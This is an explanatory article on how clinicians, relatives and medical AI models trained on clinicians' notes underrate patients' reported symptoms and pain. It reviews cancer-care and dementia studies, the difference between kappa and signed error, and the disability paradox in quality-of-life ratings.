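# Medical AI and the underrating of patients' symptoms, pain and quality of life

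## What does it mean to underrate how a patient feels?

Doctors and nurses tend to record fewer and milder symptoms than patients report. Many medical AI systems learn from clinicians' notes, severity ratings and treatment decisions, so they may pick up the same errors. A system may underrate every patient's symptoms, or it may have the separate fault of underrating some groups' symptoms more than others'.

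For example, a patient on a hospital ward marks their pain as 8 on a scale from 0 (no pain) to 10 (the worst imaginable). The nurse judges it to be a 6 and writes "moderate discomfort" in the note. Developers later train a model on thousands of such notes, in which the patient's 8 may not appear. The model learns to predict "moderate discomfort" for patients like this one, and when the developers check its output against the notes, that prediction counts as correct.

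### Whose report counts

The 8 is a patient-reported outcome (PRO). The FDA, the US drug regulator, defines a PRO in its *Patient-Focused Drug Development Glossary* as a report that comes directly from the patient, without interpretation by a clinician or anyone else. A nurse can read the question aloud and write down the reply, as long as the nurse records only the patient's answer. A patient-reported outcome measure (PROM) is a standard questionnaire that turns such replies into scores.

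The nurse's 6 is a clinician rating, a doctor's or nurse's judgement of the patient's state. The FDA accepts such ratings for many purposes but says they cannot directly assess symptoms that only the patient knows, such as the intensity of pain.

A proxy rating is an answer that someone else, often a relative or carer, gives on the patient's behalf. It may be the only kind of report available for infants and people with severe dementia. The FDA also has a narrower category, the observer-reported outcome, which covers only what a bystander can see, such as how many times a child vomits. A daughter can observe that her father winced when he stood up, but if she rates his pain at 7, she is estimating something she can't observe.

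A patient's own report adds little when an instrument can settle the question, as a thermometer does for fever. No such instrument exists for pain, fatigue or nausea. In 2020 the International Association for the Study of Pain adopted a definition of pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that accompanies tissue damage or resembles one that does (Raja, Carr and colleagues, *The Revised IASP definition of pain*). According to the accompanying notes, pain is always personal, and nobody can infer it from activity in sensory neurons alone. If a symptom is an experience, the person having it is better placed than anyone else to report on it.

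This does not make patients infallible. While the association was revising its definition, the philosopher Peter Singer and two colleagues pointed out that the old wording conflated being in pain with how we tell that someone is in pain. A patient's report is evidence of pain, usually the best available, but it is not the pain itself. The association's 2019 draft said that a person's report should be "accepted as such and respected"; the final text says only that it should be respected. The final notes also describe speech as one of several behaviours that express pain, which allows for pain in patients who cannot speak.

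A more difficult objection is that clinicians and patients may use the numbers differently. A nurse who has spent years treating burn victims might see exactly what a patient feels and still call it a 6, because the nurse reserves 10 for worse pain than the patient does. Even then, any reader or model that treats the recorded 6 as the patient's own rating will get the patient's pain wrong. Questionnaires have weaknesses too, but self-report remains the usual reference for these symptoms because every alternative is a less direct measure of what the patient feels.

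### One symptom on two scales

Cancer medicine is a good place to compare clinicians' reports with patients' own, because the US National Cancer Institute publishes a scale for each. Clinicians grade side effects with the *Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events* (CTCAE). In version 6.0 (2025), grade 1 is mild, 2 moderate, 3 severe, 4 life-threatening and 5 death. Patients answer a companion questionnaire, PRO-CTCAE, which has 124 questions on 78 symptoms, most scored from 0 to 4.

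The National Cancer Institute's *NCI- PRO-CTCAE® ITEMS-ENGLISH (UNIVERSAL)* (2023) has two questions for patients about nausea in the last seven days. The clinician chooses a single grade for nausea.

| Score | CTCAE grade (clinician) | PRO-CTCAE: how often | PRO-CTCAE: severity at its worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No nausea recorded | Never | None |
| 1 | Loss of appetite, eating habits unchanged | Rarely | Mild |
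| 2 | Eats less, but without significant weight loss, dehydration or malnutrition; or needs intravenous treatment | Occasionally | Moderate |
| 3 | Takes in too little food or fluid; or needs tube feeding, intravenous nutrition or a hospital stay | Frequently | Severe |
| 4 | No such grade | Almost constantly | Very severe |

The rows of this table do not match up because the clinician grades how nausea affects eating, while the patient reports how it feels. A patient who feels severely sick almost all day but still forces down every meal would score 4 for frequency and 3 for severity, yet a clinician who followed the criteria exactly could record grade 1.

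The scales are more alike for pain. CTCAE grades pain as mild, moderate or severe, but it also ties grade 2 to trouble with tasks such as shopping and cooking, and grade 3 to trouble with washing and dressing. PRO-CTCAE has separate questions on how often the pain comes, how bad it gets and how much it interferes with daily life. Similarly, for fatigue, the clinician considers whether rest relieves it and which activities it limits, and the patient scores its severity and interference.

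Clinicians listen to patients before choosing a grade, but Mitchell, Altshuler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the multidimensional aspects of tolerability*, note that clinicians interpret what they hear and, because they mostly grade at clinic visits, may miss what happens in between. PRO-CTCAE depends on patients' memory instead, which seems to do little harm over one week. Mitchell (2020), in *National Cancer Institute's Patient-Reported Outcomes version of the Common Terminology Criteria*, summarises a comparison in which 110 patients' recollections of the past week corresponded well to their daily ratings, but recollections over two to four weeks corresponded less well. Mitchell (2020) also warns that a PRO-CTCAE score is not a CTCAE grade.

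A high patient score beside a low clinician grade therefore does not prove underrating. *Illustrative Integration of Patient-Reported Outcomes Version of the Common Terminology Criteria* (2026) describes a patient in an early dose-finding trial who gave diarrhoea the top score of 4 for frequency, while the clinicians recorded grade 2. Both entries could be right on their own scales. The patient also scored dry mouth at 3, severe, but the clinicians recorded no dry mouth at all, which a difference between the scales does not explain.

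### Agreement and direction

Researchers who compare two raters often report kappa, a measure of how far they agree beyond what luck would produce. Let $p_o$ be the share of cases on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree if each handed out verdicts at random, at his or her usual rate. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) give the example of two obstetricians who each sort 20 recordings of a baby's heartbeat into normal and abnormal. They agree on 17, or 85%. One obstetrician calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%, so chance alone would produce agreement on (0.30 × 0.45) + (0.70 × 0.55), or about 52%, which gives a kappa of 0.69.

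Kappa would be the same if the two obstetricians swapped places, so it cannot show which rater scores lower. That requires the signed error, which is the clinician's or model's score minus the patient's own. In the opening case it is 6 − 8 = −2. On any scale where higher numbers mean worse symptoms, a negative result means underrating.

Kappa and signed error can point in opposite directions. Suppose two nurses each rate the same four patients.

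| | Patient's own score | Nurse A | Error of A | Nurse B | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 3 | +1 |
| Patient 2 | 4 | 3 | −1 | 7 | +3 |
| Patient 3 | 6 | 5 | −1 | 3 | −3 |
| Patient 4 | 8 | 7 | −1 | 7 | −1 |
| Average | 5 | 4 | −1 | 5 | 0 |

Kappa can be computed on whether each score counts as "severe", meaning 5 or more. Nurse A agrees with all four patients about whether their pain is severe, so A's kappa is 1, even though A underrates every patient's pain. Nurse B agrees with two of the four, as would be expected by chance, so B's kappa is 0. B's scores are not too low on average, so B judges pain badly but does not underrate it. A hospital would need to correct each nurse's errors differently.

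Something like nurse B's pattern occurs in real clinics. Huynh-Dagher, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Concordance between patient-reported outcomes and CTCAE clinician-reported toxicities during outpatient chemotherapy courses*, compared 519 questionnaires from chemotherapy patients at a French hospital with their oncologists' grades. They had 360 pairs of ratings for peripheral neuropathy, the numbness and tingling that follow nerve damage. Oncologists recorded severe neuropathy as often as patients reported it, nine times each, but never on the same questionnaire. Because severe neuropathy was rare, patients and oncologists still agreed about whether it was severe in 95% of pairs. Chance would have produced slightly more agreement, so kappa for this judgment, calculated from these counts, is just below zero.

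One grade down, the direction of the difference depended on the symptom. Oncologists gave neuropathy a grade 2 on 52 occasions and patients did so on 18, while for nausea the counts were 13 for oncologists and 45 for patients. The kappas for the whole scale, weighted so that large disagreements count for more than small ones, were 0.43 for neuropathy and 0.31 for nausea. They don't show that oncologists tended to grade neuropathy higher than patients did and nausea lower.

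These comparisons also depend on putting patients' and clinicians' ratings on one scale. To do this, Huynh-Dagher and colleagues used published tables that convert a patient's several answers into a single CTCAE-like grade. They point out that the tables are based only on clinical investigators' judgement, so the patients' grades may already reflect clinicians' views of what counts as severe.

### What a model learns from the record

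A clinical prediction model is essentially a formula with many adjustable numbers. Its developers gather past cases, each with inputs (such as the patient's age, pulse, test results and the text of earlier notes) and a label, which is the recorded answer they want the model to predict. In training, a computer repeatedly feeds the inputs through the formula, compares the result with the label, and adjusts the numbers slightly to bring the next result closer. The developers then test the model on cases they had kept aside, again by comparing its output with the labels.

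This procedure accounts for the patient's pain only if someone has included it in the data. If the label is the nurse's rating of 6, a model that outputs 6 for the patient who reported 8 has a signed error of 0 against the label and −2 against the patient's report, so it gets a perfect score when tested against the label. Adding the patient's 8 to the inputs does not by itself fix this, because the model can learn that an 8 from the patient goes with a 6 from the nurse. Random errors by individual nurses tend to average out over thousands of cases, but a consistent bias in one direction does not.

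A model learns to predict the label its developers choose, which can be a clinician's rating, a treatment decision such as whether a doctor prescribed a strong painkiller, or the patient's own score. Models trained on these three labels would learn to predict different things, even if they had identical inputs and their makers described them all as predicting pain.

A general language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, learns differently. Its developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, then train it further to give answers that people or other models judge to be good. This doesn't require a table of patients with a pain label for each. When a doctor or patient types in a description, the model's answer draws on whatever mixture of textbooks, case reports and patients' own accounts it was trained on. The model may well have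 picked up clinicians' habits from the medical writing, but it may also have picked up patients' complaints about those habits, so it is hard to predict which way it will lean. Because it has no set of labels to examine, as a predictor trained on hospital data does, one mostly has to test its answers. The difference is less clear when a hospital trains a language model further on its own notes, because the notes then serve as labels.

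### A general gap and a group gap

Whether clinicians or models rate everyone's symptoms too low is a separate question from whether they rate some groups' symptoms lower than others' when the patients report the same severity.

A model has a general gap if its average signed error over all patients is negative. It has a group gap if its signed error differs between groups of patients who gave the same score. Either gap can exist without the other. A model that takes two points off every patient's pain score has a general gap of −2 and no group gap. If a model adds a point for men and takes one off for women, and half the patients are women, it has no general gap, but it scores a woman who reports an 8 two points lower than a man who reports an 8.

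The condition about equal reported severity matters because a rater can treat equal reports equally and still underrate one group more on average. Imagine a nurse who records a 6 whenever a patient reports an 8, and a 4 whenever a patient reports a 4, whoever the patient is. If one group mostly reports 8s and another mostly reports 4s, the nurse's average error will be close to −2 for the first group and close to 0 for the second. The difference arises because the nurse underrates severe pain in everyone, though this may still do one group more harm than the other. It also needs a different remedy from unequal treatment of equal reports. Recording patients' 8s as 8s would correct the nurse's ratings for both groups, whereas adding a point to every patient's score would leave the model that favours men exactly as unequal as before.

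## How far do clinicians' ratings of symptoms fall below patients' own?

In nearly every large comparison, clinicians rate most symptoms lower than patients do. The average difference is often less than half a grade on a four-grade scale, but clinicians rate many patients' symptoms far too low or miss them altogether. Some of the difference comes from how researchers collect and match the two ratings.

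### The size of the gap in cancer care

*Health care providers underestimate symptom intensities of cancer patients* (Laugsand, Sprangers and colleagues, 2010) compared 1,933 pairs of patient and clinician ratings from 17 centres in 11 European countries. All the patients were taking strong opioids for cancer pain, and most were in hospital. Each patient answered a questionnaire about 11 symptoms over the past week. On the same day, a nurse or doctor independently rated the same symptoms as absent, mild, moderate or severe.

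The clinicians' average was lower for all 11. The table shows eight of them. The fourth column gives the clinicians' percentage divided by the patients', calculated from unrounded figures.

| Symptom | Moderate or severe according to patients | Moderate or severe according to clinicians | Clinicians' figure as a share of patients' | Average signed error, in grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | 71% | 54% | 76% | −0.44 |
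| Pain | 67% | 47% | 71% | −0.40 |
| Loss of appetite | 47% | 25% | 52% | −0.58 |
| Depression | 31% | 17% | 54% | −0.38 |
| Breathlessness | 30% | 16% | 55% | −0.39 |
| Nausea | 27% | 14% | 51% | −0.38 |
| Vomiting | 14% | 6% | 43% | −0.28 |
| Diarrhoea | 14% | 6% | 40% | −0.28 |

The average errors are small partly because the clinician's and patient's ratings were identical in more than half of all pairs. Clinicians rated symptoms two or three grades lower than patients did in about 11% of pairs, and two or three grades higher in about 1%.

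Clinicians rated symptoms at least two grades lower than patients did in 3% of ratings in Italy and 23% in Switzerland. Only centres that volunteered took part, so the difference may be between hospitals rather than countries. Either way, a model trained on the Swiss ratings would learn to underrate symptoms much more than one trained on the Italian ratings.

Patients in the study described the past week but clinicians rated only the past 24 hours, which probably exaggerates the gap. A patient who vomited on Monday and felt better by Friday could report vomiting while the clinician recorded none, and both would be correct.

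Di Maio and colleagues checked whether doctors recorded a side effect at all when patients reported it. They pooled three trials of breast and lung cancer treatments, with over 1,000 patients at 78 institutions in Italy and Canada. According to Oncology Nursing News' *Physicians Less Likely to Report Cancer Treatment Toxicities Than Their Patients* (2015), doctors did not report nausea in 41% of the patients who said they had it. For loss of appetite, the figure was 74%. Doctors missed fewer of the symptoms that patients called severe, from 13% for vomiting to 50% for loss of appetite.

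Studies from 2025 and 2026 find much the same. *Concordance between clinician-reported toxicities and patient-reported symptom severity* (Filis, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used data from PANTHER, a trial of two chemotherapy schedules in Sweden, Germany and Austria. Among 1,566 women, clinicians' CTCAE grades for fatigue were lower than patients' own scores in 36% to 54% of cases, depending on the schedule and the stage of treatment. The range was 23% to 38% for pain and 5% to 11% for vomiting. Agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.04 to 0.37. It was lowest for mucositis, an inflammation of the mouth, but there the researchers had to compare clinicians' grades with a question about dry mouth.

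In PANTHER, clinicians graded everything since the previous dose of chemotherapy, two or three weeks earlier, while patients described one week, so the clinicians' ratings covered more time in which symptoms could occur. Doctors also had the longer time frame in a smaller study from Turin, *Symptom Monitoring in Ovarian Cancer Patients Treated with PARP Inhibitors* (Massobrio, Attianese and colleagues, 2026). It gave PRO-CTCAE questions to 77 women on PARP inhibitors, tablets that patients take for many months to keep ovarian cancer from returning. The women described the past week and their doctors the past month. Even so, kappas for the 12 symptoms ranged from 0 to 0.15. About 65 of the 77 women reported fatigue, and doctors had not recorded it for 52 of them. Leaving out mild fatigue, doctors still did not record it for 37 women, nearly half of everyone in the study. The doctors may have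 noticed some symptoms without recording them, rather than misjudging them.

Since the gap appears whichever side has the longer time frame, the one-week question in Laugsand's study cannot be the whole reason for it.

*Comparison of recognition of symptom burden in MPN* (Manz, Heidel and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of the recent studies but makes the roughest comparison. It analysed a German registry of 3,979 people with myeloproliferative neoplasms, chronic blood cancers in which the bone marrow makes too many cells. Among patients on drugs to lower their blood counts, 86% reported fatigue and doctors recorded it in 30%. However, patients scored fatigue from 0 to 10 while doctors only ticked yes or no, so a patient who scored 1 counted as having fatigue. With a threshold of 4, the patients' figure falls to 56%, still almost twice the doctors'. The two ratings could also be up to three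 months apart, which would lower the agreement between them but would not obviously make the doctors' figures lower rather than higher.

### Are visible symptoms easier to rate?

Researchers often explain these differences by saying that clinicians rate symptoms most accurately when they can observe them. A nurse can see vomiting but has to be told about nausea or worry.

The NeuroPRO study, reported by Dejonckheere, Layer and colleagues (2026) in *Discordance between clinician- and patient-reported outcomes during radiotherapy for brain metastases*, followed 63 patients in Bonn whose cancer had spread to the brain. Patients gave higher scores than their doctors on 27 of 32 items. Agreement, measured with a statistic related to kappa but better suited to rare symptoms, was 0.96 for vomiting and 0.94 for seizures, but 0.39 for depression and 0.30 for worry. Problems with thinking and memory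 can be even harder to spot. In *Prevalence of patient-reported and clinician-graded cognitive symptomatic adverse events in older patients* (2026), 19% of patients with advanced cancer reported at least moderate cognitive symptoms four to six weeks into the study, but clinicians recorded them in 0.5%.

Wintner, Sztankay and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial of 1,067 patients at 11 hospitals in *Inter-rater reliability of CTCAE assessments with or without EORTC patient-reported outcome data*. Two clinicians independently graded each patient's side effects, and for half the patients they could read the patient's own answers first. The clinicians agreed more closely on 13 of 17 symptoms when they could read these answers. Agreement improved most for memory, irritability, concentration, depression and anxiety, none of which a clinician can see directly. It did not improve significantly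 for pain. The trial measured consistency rather than underrating, since two clinicians who agree may both rate a symptom too low.

Several findings don't fit the explanation, though:

- In the Italian and Canadian trials, 552 patients reported hair loss, which is about as visible as a side effect can be, and doctors did not record it for 360 of them.
- A set of scales can settle whether someone has lost weight. In the German registry, 26% of patients reported weight loss and doctors recorded it in 6%. Of the 120 patients who scored their weight loss at 7 or more out of 10, doctors recorded it in only 45.
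- Patients in *Patient Versus Clinician Reported Symptoms Agreement in Advanced Metastatic Bladder Cancer Patients* (2025) reported pain and swelling at the injection site on 66% of occasions, and clinicians on 0.4%.
- Fatigue is invisible and shows one of the widest gaps in most studies, but in NeuroPRO the doctors' average was only 0.13 grades below the patients'. Their largest error, −1.00, was for breathlessness.

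The NeuroPRO doctors conducted structured interviews and had to grade every item at every visit, so they always asked about fatigue. Dejonckheere and colleagues also found better agreement on symptoms that radiotherapy is known to cause, and suggest that clinicians are most accurate when they expect the symptom from the treatment. Hair loss may be an exception, because doctors surely expected it from chemotherapy and perhaps for that reason did not think it worth recording.

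Visible symptoms such as vomiting and seizures also look easier to rate than they are, because most patients in these studies do not have them, and clinicians and patients easily agree when a symptom is absent. In Laugsand's table, vomiting and diarrhoea have the smallest average errors, but clinicians counted well under half as many moderate or severe cases of each as patients did, a worse ratio than for pain or fatigue. This does not prove that vomiting is harder to rate, since the 24-hour window probably reduced clinicians' accuracy most for symptoms that come and go. But a small average error is still weak evidence that clinicians recognise a symptom in the patients who have it.

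So visibility probably helps, but it seems to matter at least as much whether the clinician asks about the symptom, expects it and thinks it worth recording.

### Severity and experience

Studies of pain cover many settings besides cancer clinics. Of 80 studies published between 1990 and 2016 that compared health professionals' pain ratings with patients' own, 62 found that professionals underestimated pain, 17 found no difference and one found overestimation. The underestimation tended to grow as the pain got worse.

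Part of that growth occurs because the pain scale stops at 0 and 10. Even if a nurse has no tendency to underrate pain, any error will be too high for a patient who reports 0 and too low for one who reports 10. *Underestimation of Pain by Health-Care Providers* (Prkachin, Solomon and Ross, 2007) describes a study of men recovering from prostate surgery that fits this pattern. Nurses were most likely to overrate men who reported no pain and to underrate those who reported mild to intense pain. These limits cannot explain why professionals' ratings are also lower on average across all patients. In one emergency department study that the paper cites, nurses' ratings were 54% to 68% as high as patients'.

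Clinicians seem more likely to notice a symptom when it is severe. Doctors in the German registry recorded weight loss in 18% of the patients who reported any and in 38% of those who scored it at 7 or more. A doctor may therefore be more likely to notice severe pain than mild pain, but still rate the severe pain further below the patient's score.

Evidence is mixed on whether more experienced clinicians underrate pain more. In a study of burn patients, experienced nurses tended to underrate pain and less experienced nurses tended to overrate it. Prkachin and colleagues list a few other studies that found more underrating with experience, and four that found no such effect.

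They also describe an experiment of their own that suggests how experience might affect ratings. Volunteers watched short clips of patients' faces and judged whether each showed pain. Before each test clip, one group saw no other clips of pain, and the other groups saw one, five or ten clips of people in strong pain. All the groups were equally good at telling pain from no pain, but the more strong pain people had seen, the less willing they were to say that the next face showed pain. Watching a few minutes of video is very different from working on a ward for years, but the result supports the idea that clinicians can see what patients feel and still rate it lower.

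Seeing a lot of pain does not always make people underrate it more. In another of the group's studies, physiotherapists and occupational therapists underrated shoulder pain more than people who had spent little time around pain sufferers did, but people who had lived with someone in chronic pain underrated it less.

Clinicians underrate pain even when they know the patient's own score, though by less. Doctors and nurses who saw only patients' faces rated the pain about 4 points too low on a 15-point scale. When they also saw the patient's rating, they were 2.5 points too low, and when the researchers added that some patients were faking to get opioids, the error grew to about 3.5 points. Such suspicion could fall on some patients more than others, although neither Laugsand's team nor Manz's found a clear difference between men and women in how well clinicians' ratings agreed with patients'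 own.

### Symptoms that patients had before treatment

Many people already have symptoms when they join a cancer trial. If patients report those symptoms during treatment and clinicians leave them out because the drug did not cause them, clinicians will seem to be missing side effects.

Atkinson, Dueck and colleagues (2019), in *Clinician vs Patient Reporting of Baseline and Postbaseline Symptoms*, compared how often patients and clinicians reported each of 24 symptoms in 26 trials with 2,608 patients. When they counted symptoms reported at any time after treatment began, the rates differed significantly for 21 symptoms, and patients' rates were higher for 16 of those (76%). When they counted only symptoms that had become worse since the start of the trial, the rates differed for 16 symptoms, and patients' rates were higher for nine (56%). Clinicians' rates were higher for the other seven,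 which included fatigue, cough and loss of appetite.

This is a serious warning for anyone who uses patients' reports to count a drug's side effects. It is much weaker evidence that clinicians judge correctly how patients feel, because clinicians had missed so much at the start. Before treatment, 93% of patients reported fatigue, but clinicians recorded it in 43%. A patient might have the same moderate fatigue throughout, while her doctor overlooks it at the first visit and records it at the second. Her own scores would show no change, but the doctor's grades would show a new side effect. The adjustment would count this as the doctor reporting more than the patient.

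Clinicians sometimes grade symptoms higher than patients do, as the French oncologists did with neuropathy. Filis and colleagues write that this happened in fewer than 5% of observations in PANTHER, but their counts of any symptom versus none contradict this. Halfway through the standard schedule, clinicians alone reported nausea in 26% of patients, and patients alone reported it in 14%. By the end of treatment, clinicians alone reported pain in 26% of patients, and patients alone reported it in 20%. Some of this may be because clinicians' ratings covered three weeks and patients' covered only one. Clinicians' ratings would therefore include nausea that came just after an infusion and passed before the patient's week began.

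### Do the two ratings answer different questions?

Defenders of clinicians' CTCAE grades can reply that the scale is meant to evaluate safety, as Mitchell and colleagues note, and was never meant to measure how a patient feels. A doctor may reasonably leave pain off a list of side effects if they think the tumour, rather than the drug, is causing it.

In one trial of a colorectal cancer treatment, doctors gave almost every patient a grade of 0 for eight common symptoms before treatment began. Yet 55 of the 137 patients (40%) said they had at least one of these symptoms "quite a bit" or "very much". *Patient‐reported symptom burden as a prognostic factor*, which reports these figures, notes that clinicians generally use CTCAE, the grading scale, to record the effects of treatment rather than those of the cancer itself. The trial also excluded patients with a grade of 2 or more, which may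 have encouraged doctors to give low grades.

The size of the gap also depends on which questionnaire patients answer. *A study demonstrating users' preference for the adapted-REQUITE patient-reported outcome questionnaire* had people with lung cancer answer two questionnaires about the same six symptoms. On PRO-CTCAE, 9% of answers were in the two most severe grades, compared with 2% on the adapted-REQUITE questionnaire. Clinicians' grades matched the adapted-REQUITE answers exactly in 70% to 84% of cases, depending on the item, and were almost always within one grade, so a researcher using only that questionnaire could have concluded that clinicians rated symptoms fairly accurately.

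So the objection probably explains much of the gap in studies that compare CTCAE grades with patients' scores. It cannot explain the whole gap, because clinicians also give lower ratings than patients when both answer the same question on the same scale, as they do in many pain studies.

### When the gap cancels out

The best evidence in clinicians' favour is *Randomized trials with quality of life endpoints* (1997), which compares over 33,000 pairs of ratings from two British Medical Research Council trials of palliative treatment for lung cancer. Here too, doctors and patients used a shared scale, rating the same 11 physical symptoms from one to four grades of severity. They agreed exactly 78% of the time and differed by one grade another 18% of the time. Doctors underrated severity 15% of the time, which leaves roughly 7% in which they rated it higher. Disagreement grew with severity but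 not over the course of the trials, whereas in PANTHER the underrating of pain, fatigue and diarrhoea got worse as chemotherapy went on.

Despite the underrating, the doctors' and patients' ratings led to similar conclusions about which treatment was better. This would be expected if doctors underrate both treatment groups by about the same amount, because subtracting 0.4 from every score doesn't change the difference between the groups.

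But if underrating increases with severity, doctors' ratings will understate the difference between a harsh treatment and a gentle one. *Clinician-reported symptomatic adverse events in cancer trials* reviews 207 randomised trials published between 2004 and 2017. In 133 of them (64%), patients' reports and clinicians' records of side effects did not favour the same treatment. In 104 of those, patients' reports favoured the new treatment and the side effect records did not. This is a looser test than the 1997 one, because the patients' questionnaires may not have covered the same symptoms as the clinicians' records.

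A model that estimates one patient's pain gets no help from this cancelling, because there is no second group to subtract.

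## Do observers also misjudge quality of life?

Observers also misjudge quality of life, but often in the opposite direction from symptoms. A doctor who underrates a patient's nausea thinks the patient is better off than the patient says, whereas relatives, carers or doctors judging quality of life with a disability or dementia more often think the person is worse off than the person says. Making every rating more pessimistic would therefore reduce the error about symptoms but increase the error about quality of life.

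On most quality-of-life scales, a higher score means a better quality of life, so a negative signed error here means the observer rated the patient's life worse than the patient did.

### Doctors who rate patients' health too highly

Doctors can also overrate patients' health when asked about it as a whole instead of about single symptoms. *Developing tumor-specific PRO-CTCAE item sets* (Günther, Hentschel and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of chronic myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, in which 422 patients and their 29 doctors rated the patient's general health on the same five-option scale, from "excellent" to "poor". They chose the same option only 26% of the time, and the doctor's rating was higher than the patient's in 67% of cases. Most of the patients had seen the same doctor for at least three years, so the doctors' errors did not come from not knowing the patients.

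Two studies found something similar in rare diseases in which a type of white blood cell damages the organs. In *Real-world disease burden, patient journey and treatment patterns*, doctors said that 26% of patients had no active disease, but only 13% of the patients said so. The figures in *Patient Journey, Treatment Patterns, and Disease Burden* were 25% and 12%. The second study did not define disease severity for doctors or patients, so a doctor could have been thinking of blood tests while the patient was thinking of fatigue. The same may have happened in the leukaemia study, since a drug can control the cancer and still cause cramps and exhaustion.

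### The disability paradox

Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The disability paradox*, asked why many people with serious, lasting disabilities say they have a good life when their lives seem undesirable to most outsiders. They interviewed 153 people with disabilities. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% described their quality of life as good or excellent. Similarly, *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* mentions an earlier study in which over 70% of stroke survivors, most with some remaining disability, rated their health as good or excellent.

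Researchers often cite a survey of American doctors as evidence of how outsiders view life with a disability. In *Physicians’ Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care*, Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues (2021) sampled 1,400 doctors in seven specialties and got answers from 714, a response rate of 61.0%. They asked whether "the overall quality of life of persons with significant disability" was better, the same or worse than that of other people. Most doctors (82.4%) said it was a little or a lot worse. The share was similar among doctors who had a significant disability themselves or a relative with one (84.0%) and those who did not (81.7%).

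These two results can both be true. Suppose that 54% of disabled people and 80% of everyone else have a good quality of life. Most disabled people would be living well, and the doctors would still be right that disabled people's quality of life is worse on average. The survey also asked about disability in general, which covers everything from deafness to serious mental illness. Iezzoni and colleagues acknowledge that doctors might have answered differently about particular disabilities.

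Better evidence comes from studies that compare patients' ratings of themselves with observers' ratings of the same patients. The Independent Living Institute lists a 1990 study of people in rehabilitation after spinal cord injuries. The patients rated themselves about as depressed as the general population, but hospital staff consistently thought they were more depressed than that. In Laugsand's cancer study, by contrast, clinicians underrated depression. So clinicians can overrate or underrate the same symptom, perhaps depending on what they expect of the patient's condition.

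### Relatives' and carers' ratings

Many comparisons of this kind come from dementia research, where a relative is often asked to answer for the patient. *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives* (Engel, Sokolova and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 96 studies in which patients and proxies completed the same questionnaire.

One of these questionnaires, the EQ-5D, is common in health economics. It has five questions, on mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. A formula turns the answers into a single value, where 1 means full health, 0 means a state as bad as being dead, and a negative value means a state worse than being dead. The other two questionnaires in the table, QOL-AD and DEMQOL, are specific to dementia.

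| Questionnaire | What proxies gave | Patients' average | Proxies' average | Pooled signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQ-5D-3L | Their own opinion | 0.723 | 0.554 | −0.17 |
| EQ-5D-3L | The answer they thought the patient would give | 0.626 | 0.546 | −0.08 |
| QOL-AD (13 questions) | Their own opinion | 34.7 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
| QOL-AD (13 questions) | The answer they thought the patient would give | 35.7 | 31.4 | −4.3 |
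| DEMQOL | The answer they thought the patient would give | 92.2 | 94.3 | +2.0 |

In the review, proxies rated patients' quality of life lower than patients did on every questionnaire used in more than one study, except DEMQOL. When proxies gave their own opinion, the gap also grew with dementia severity. It was 0.39 standard deviations in mild dementia, 0.74 in moderate and 1.28 in severe, though the last figure is based on only four comparisons.

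The gap between patients and proxies is about half as large in the second EQ-5D row, where proxies tried to answer as the patient would, because the patients in those studies rated themselves lower. The proxies' averages are almost the same in both rows. A fairer test is to ask the same proxies for both their own opinion and their guess at the patient's answer, and Engel and colleagues found two studies that did this. In one, patients' average EQ-5D value was 0.609, while the proxies' average was 0.492 for their own opinion and 0.555 for their guess at the patient's answer. Asking them to answer as the patient would therefore removed about half of the gap. The other study, which used QOL-AD, found the same.

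An average can also hide errors in both directions. *Health‐related Quality of Life in People living with Dementia* (Buchholz, Engel and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 174 patients with those of their carers. The carers' average EQ-5D value was 0.68, against 0.75 for the patients. But carers gave worse ratings than patients who reported no problems, and better ratings than patients who reported problems. Carers chose the middle options about twice as often as patients did, possibly because they were unsure.

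Patients' own ratings are less clearly right in dementia than elsewhere. In one study described in *Assessing the psychometric performance of EQ-5D-5L in dementia*, 76% of residents said they had no problems with washing or dressing themselves. Staff said this of 14% of residents, and relatives of 10%. Other people can observe washing, unlike pain, and the two groups of observers roughly agreed. Some residents may have forgotten how much help they get. Others may have meant that being helped did not bother them, which would be a reasonable answer about quality of life but misleading about ability.

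Carers' ratings also reflect their own state of mind. In *Generic quality of life assessment in dementia patients*, proxies' ratings of the patient correlated with the proxies' own depression scores.

### Why do observers and patients disagree?

One explanation is that people adapt. People who become disabled learn new ways of doing things and find new things to enjoy, so their lives actually improve after the initial shock. Observers who imagine only the shock will misjudge the later years. The Independent Living Institute's list includes evidence that people who have had more time to adjust are more satisfied with their lives. Adaptation is often incomplete, though. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* cites studies in which becoming disabled lowered well-being, for some people over the long term.

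Another explanation is that observers concentrate on the impairment, which psychologists call the focusing illusion. Someone who imagines using a wheelchair thinks about stairs and forgets that they would still spend most of the day on work, meals, friends and television. This explanation fits the views of people who know little about disability, but it is harder to apply to relatives who provide daily care, or to the doctors in Iezzoni's survey who had disability in their own families.

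A patient's standard of comparison may also change. Someone who used to call an ordinary day a 6 might call the same kind of day an 8 after a month in intensive care. The score would rise even though the person's life had not improved, and the patient and observer would simply be using the scale differently. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* accepts that this affects some self-reports, but concludes from earlier research that it cannot be the main reason patients rate their lives higher than healthy people imagine.

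Observers judge quality of life by different standards than patients do. According to Engel and colleagues, people with dementia tend to compare themselves with their peers, while relatives compare them with the person they used to be. Professional carers may compare them with other residents. These differences would explain why knowing a patient well does not remove the gap between the observer's rating and the patient's. When proxies gave their own opinion, relatives' scores were somewhat further from patients' scores than professional carers' scores were.

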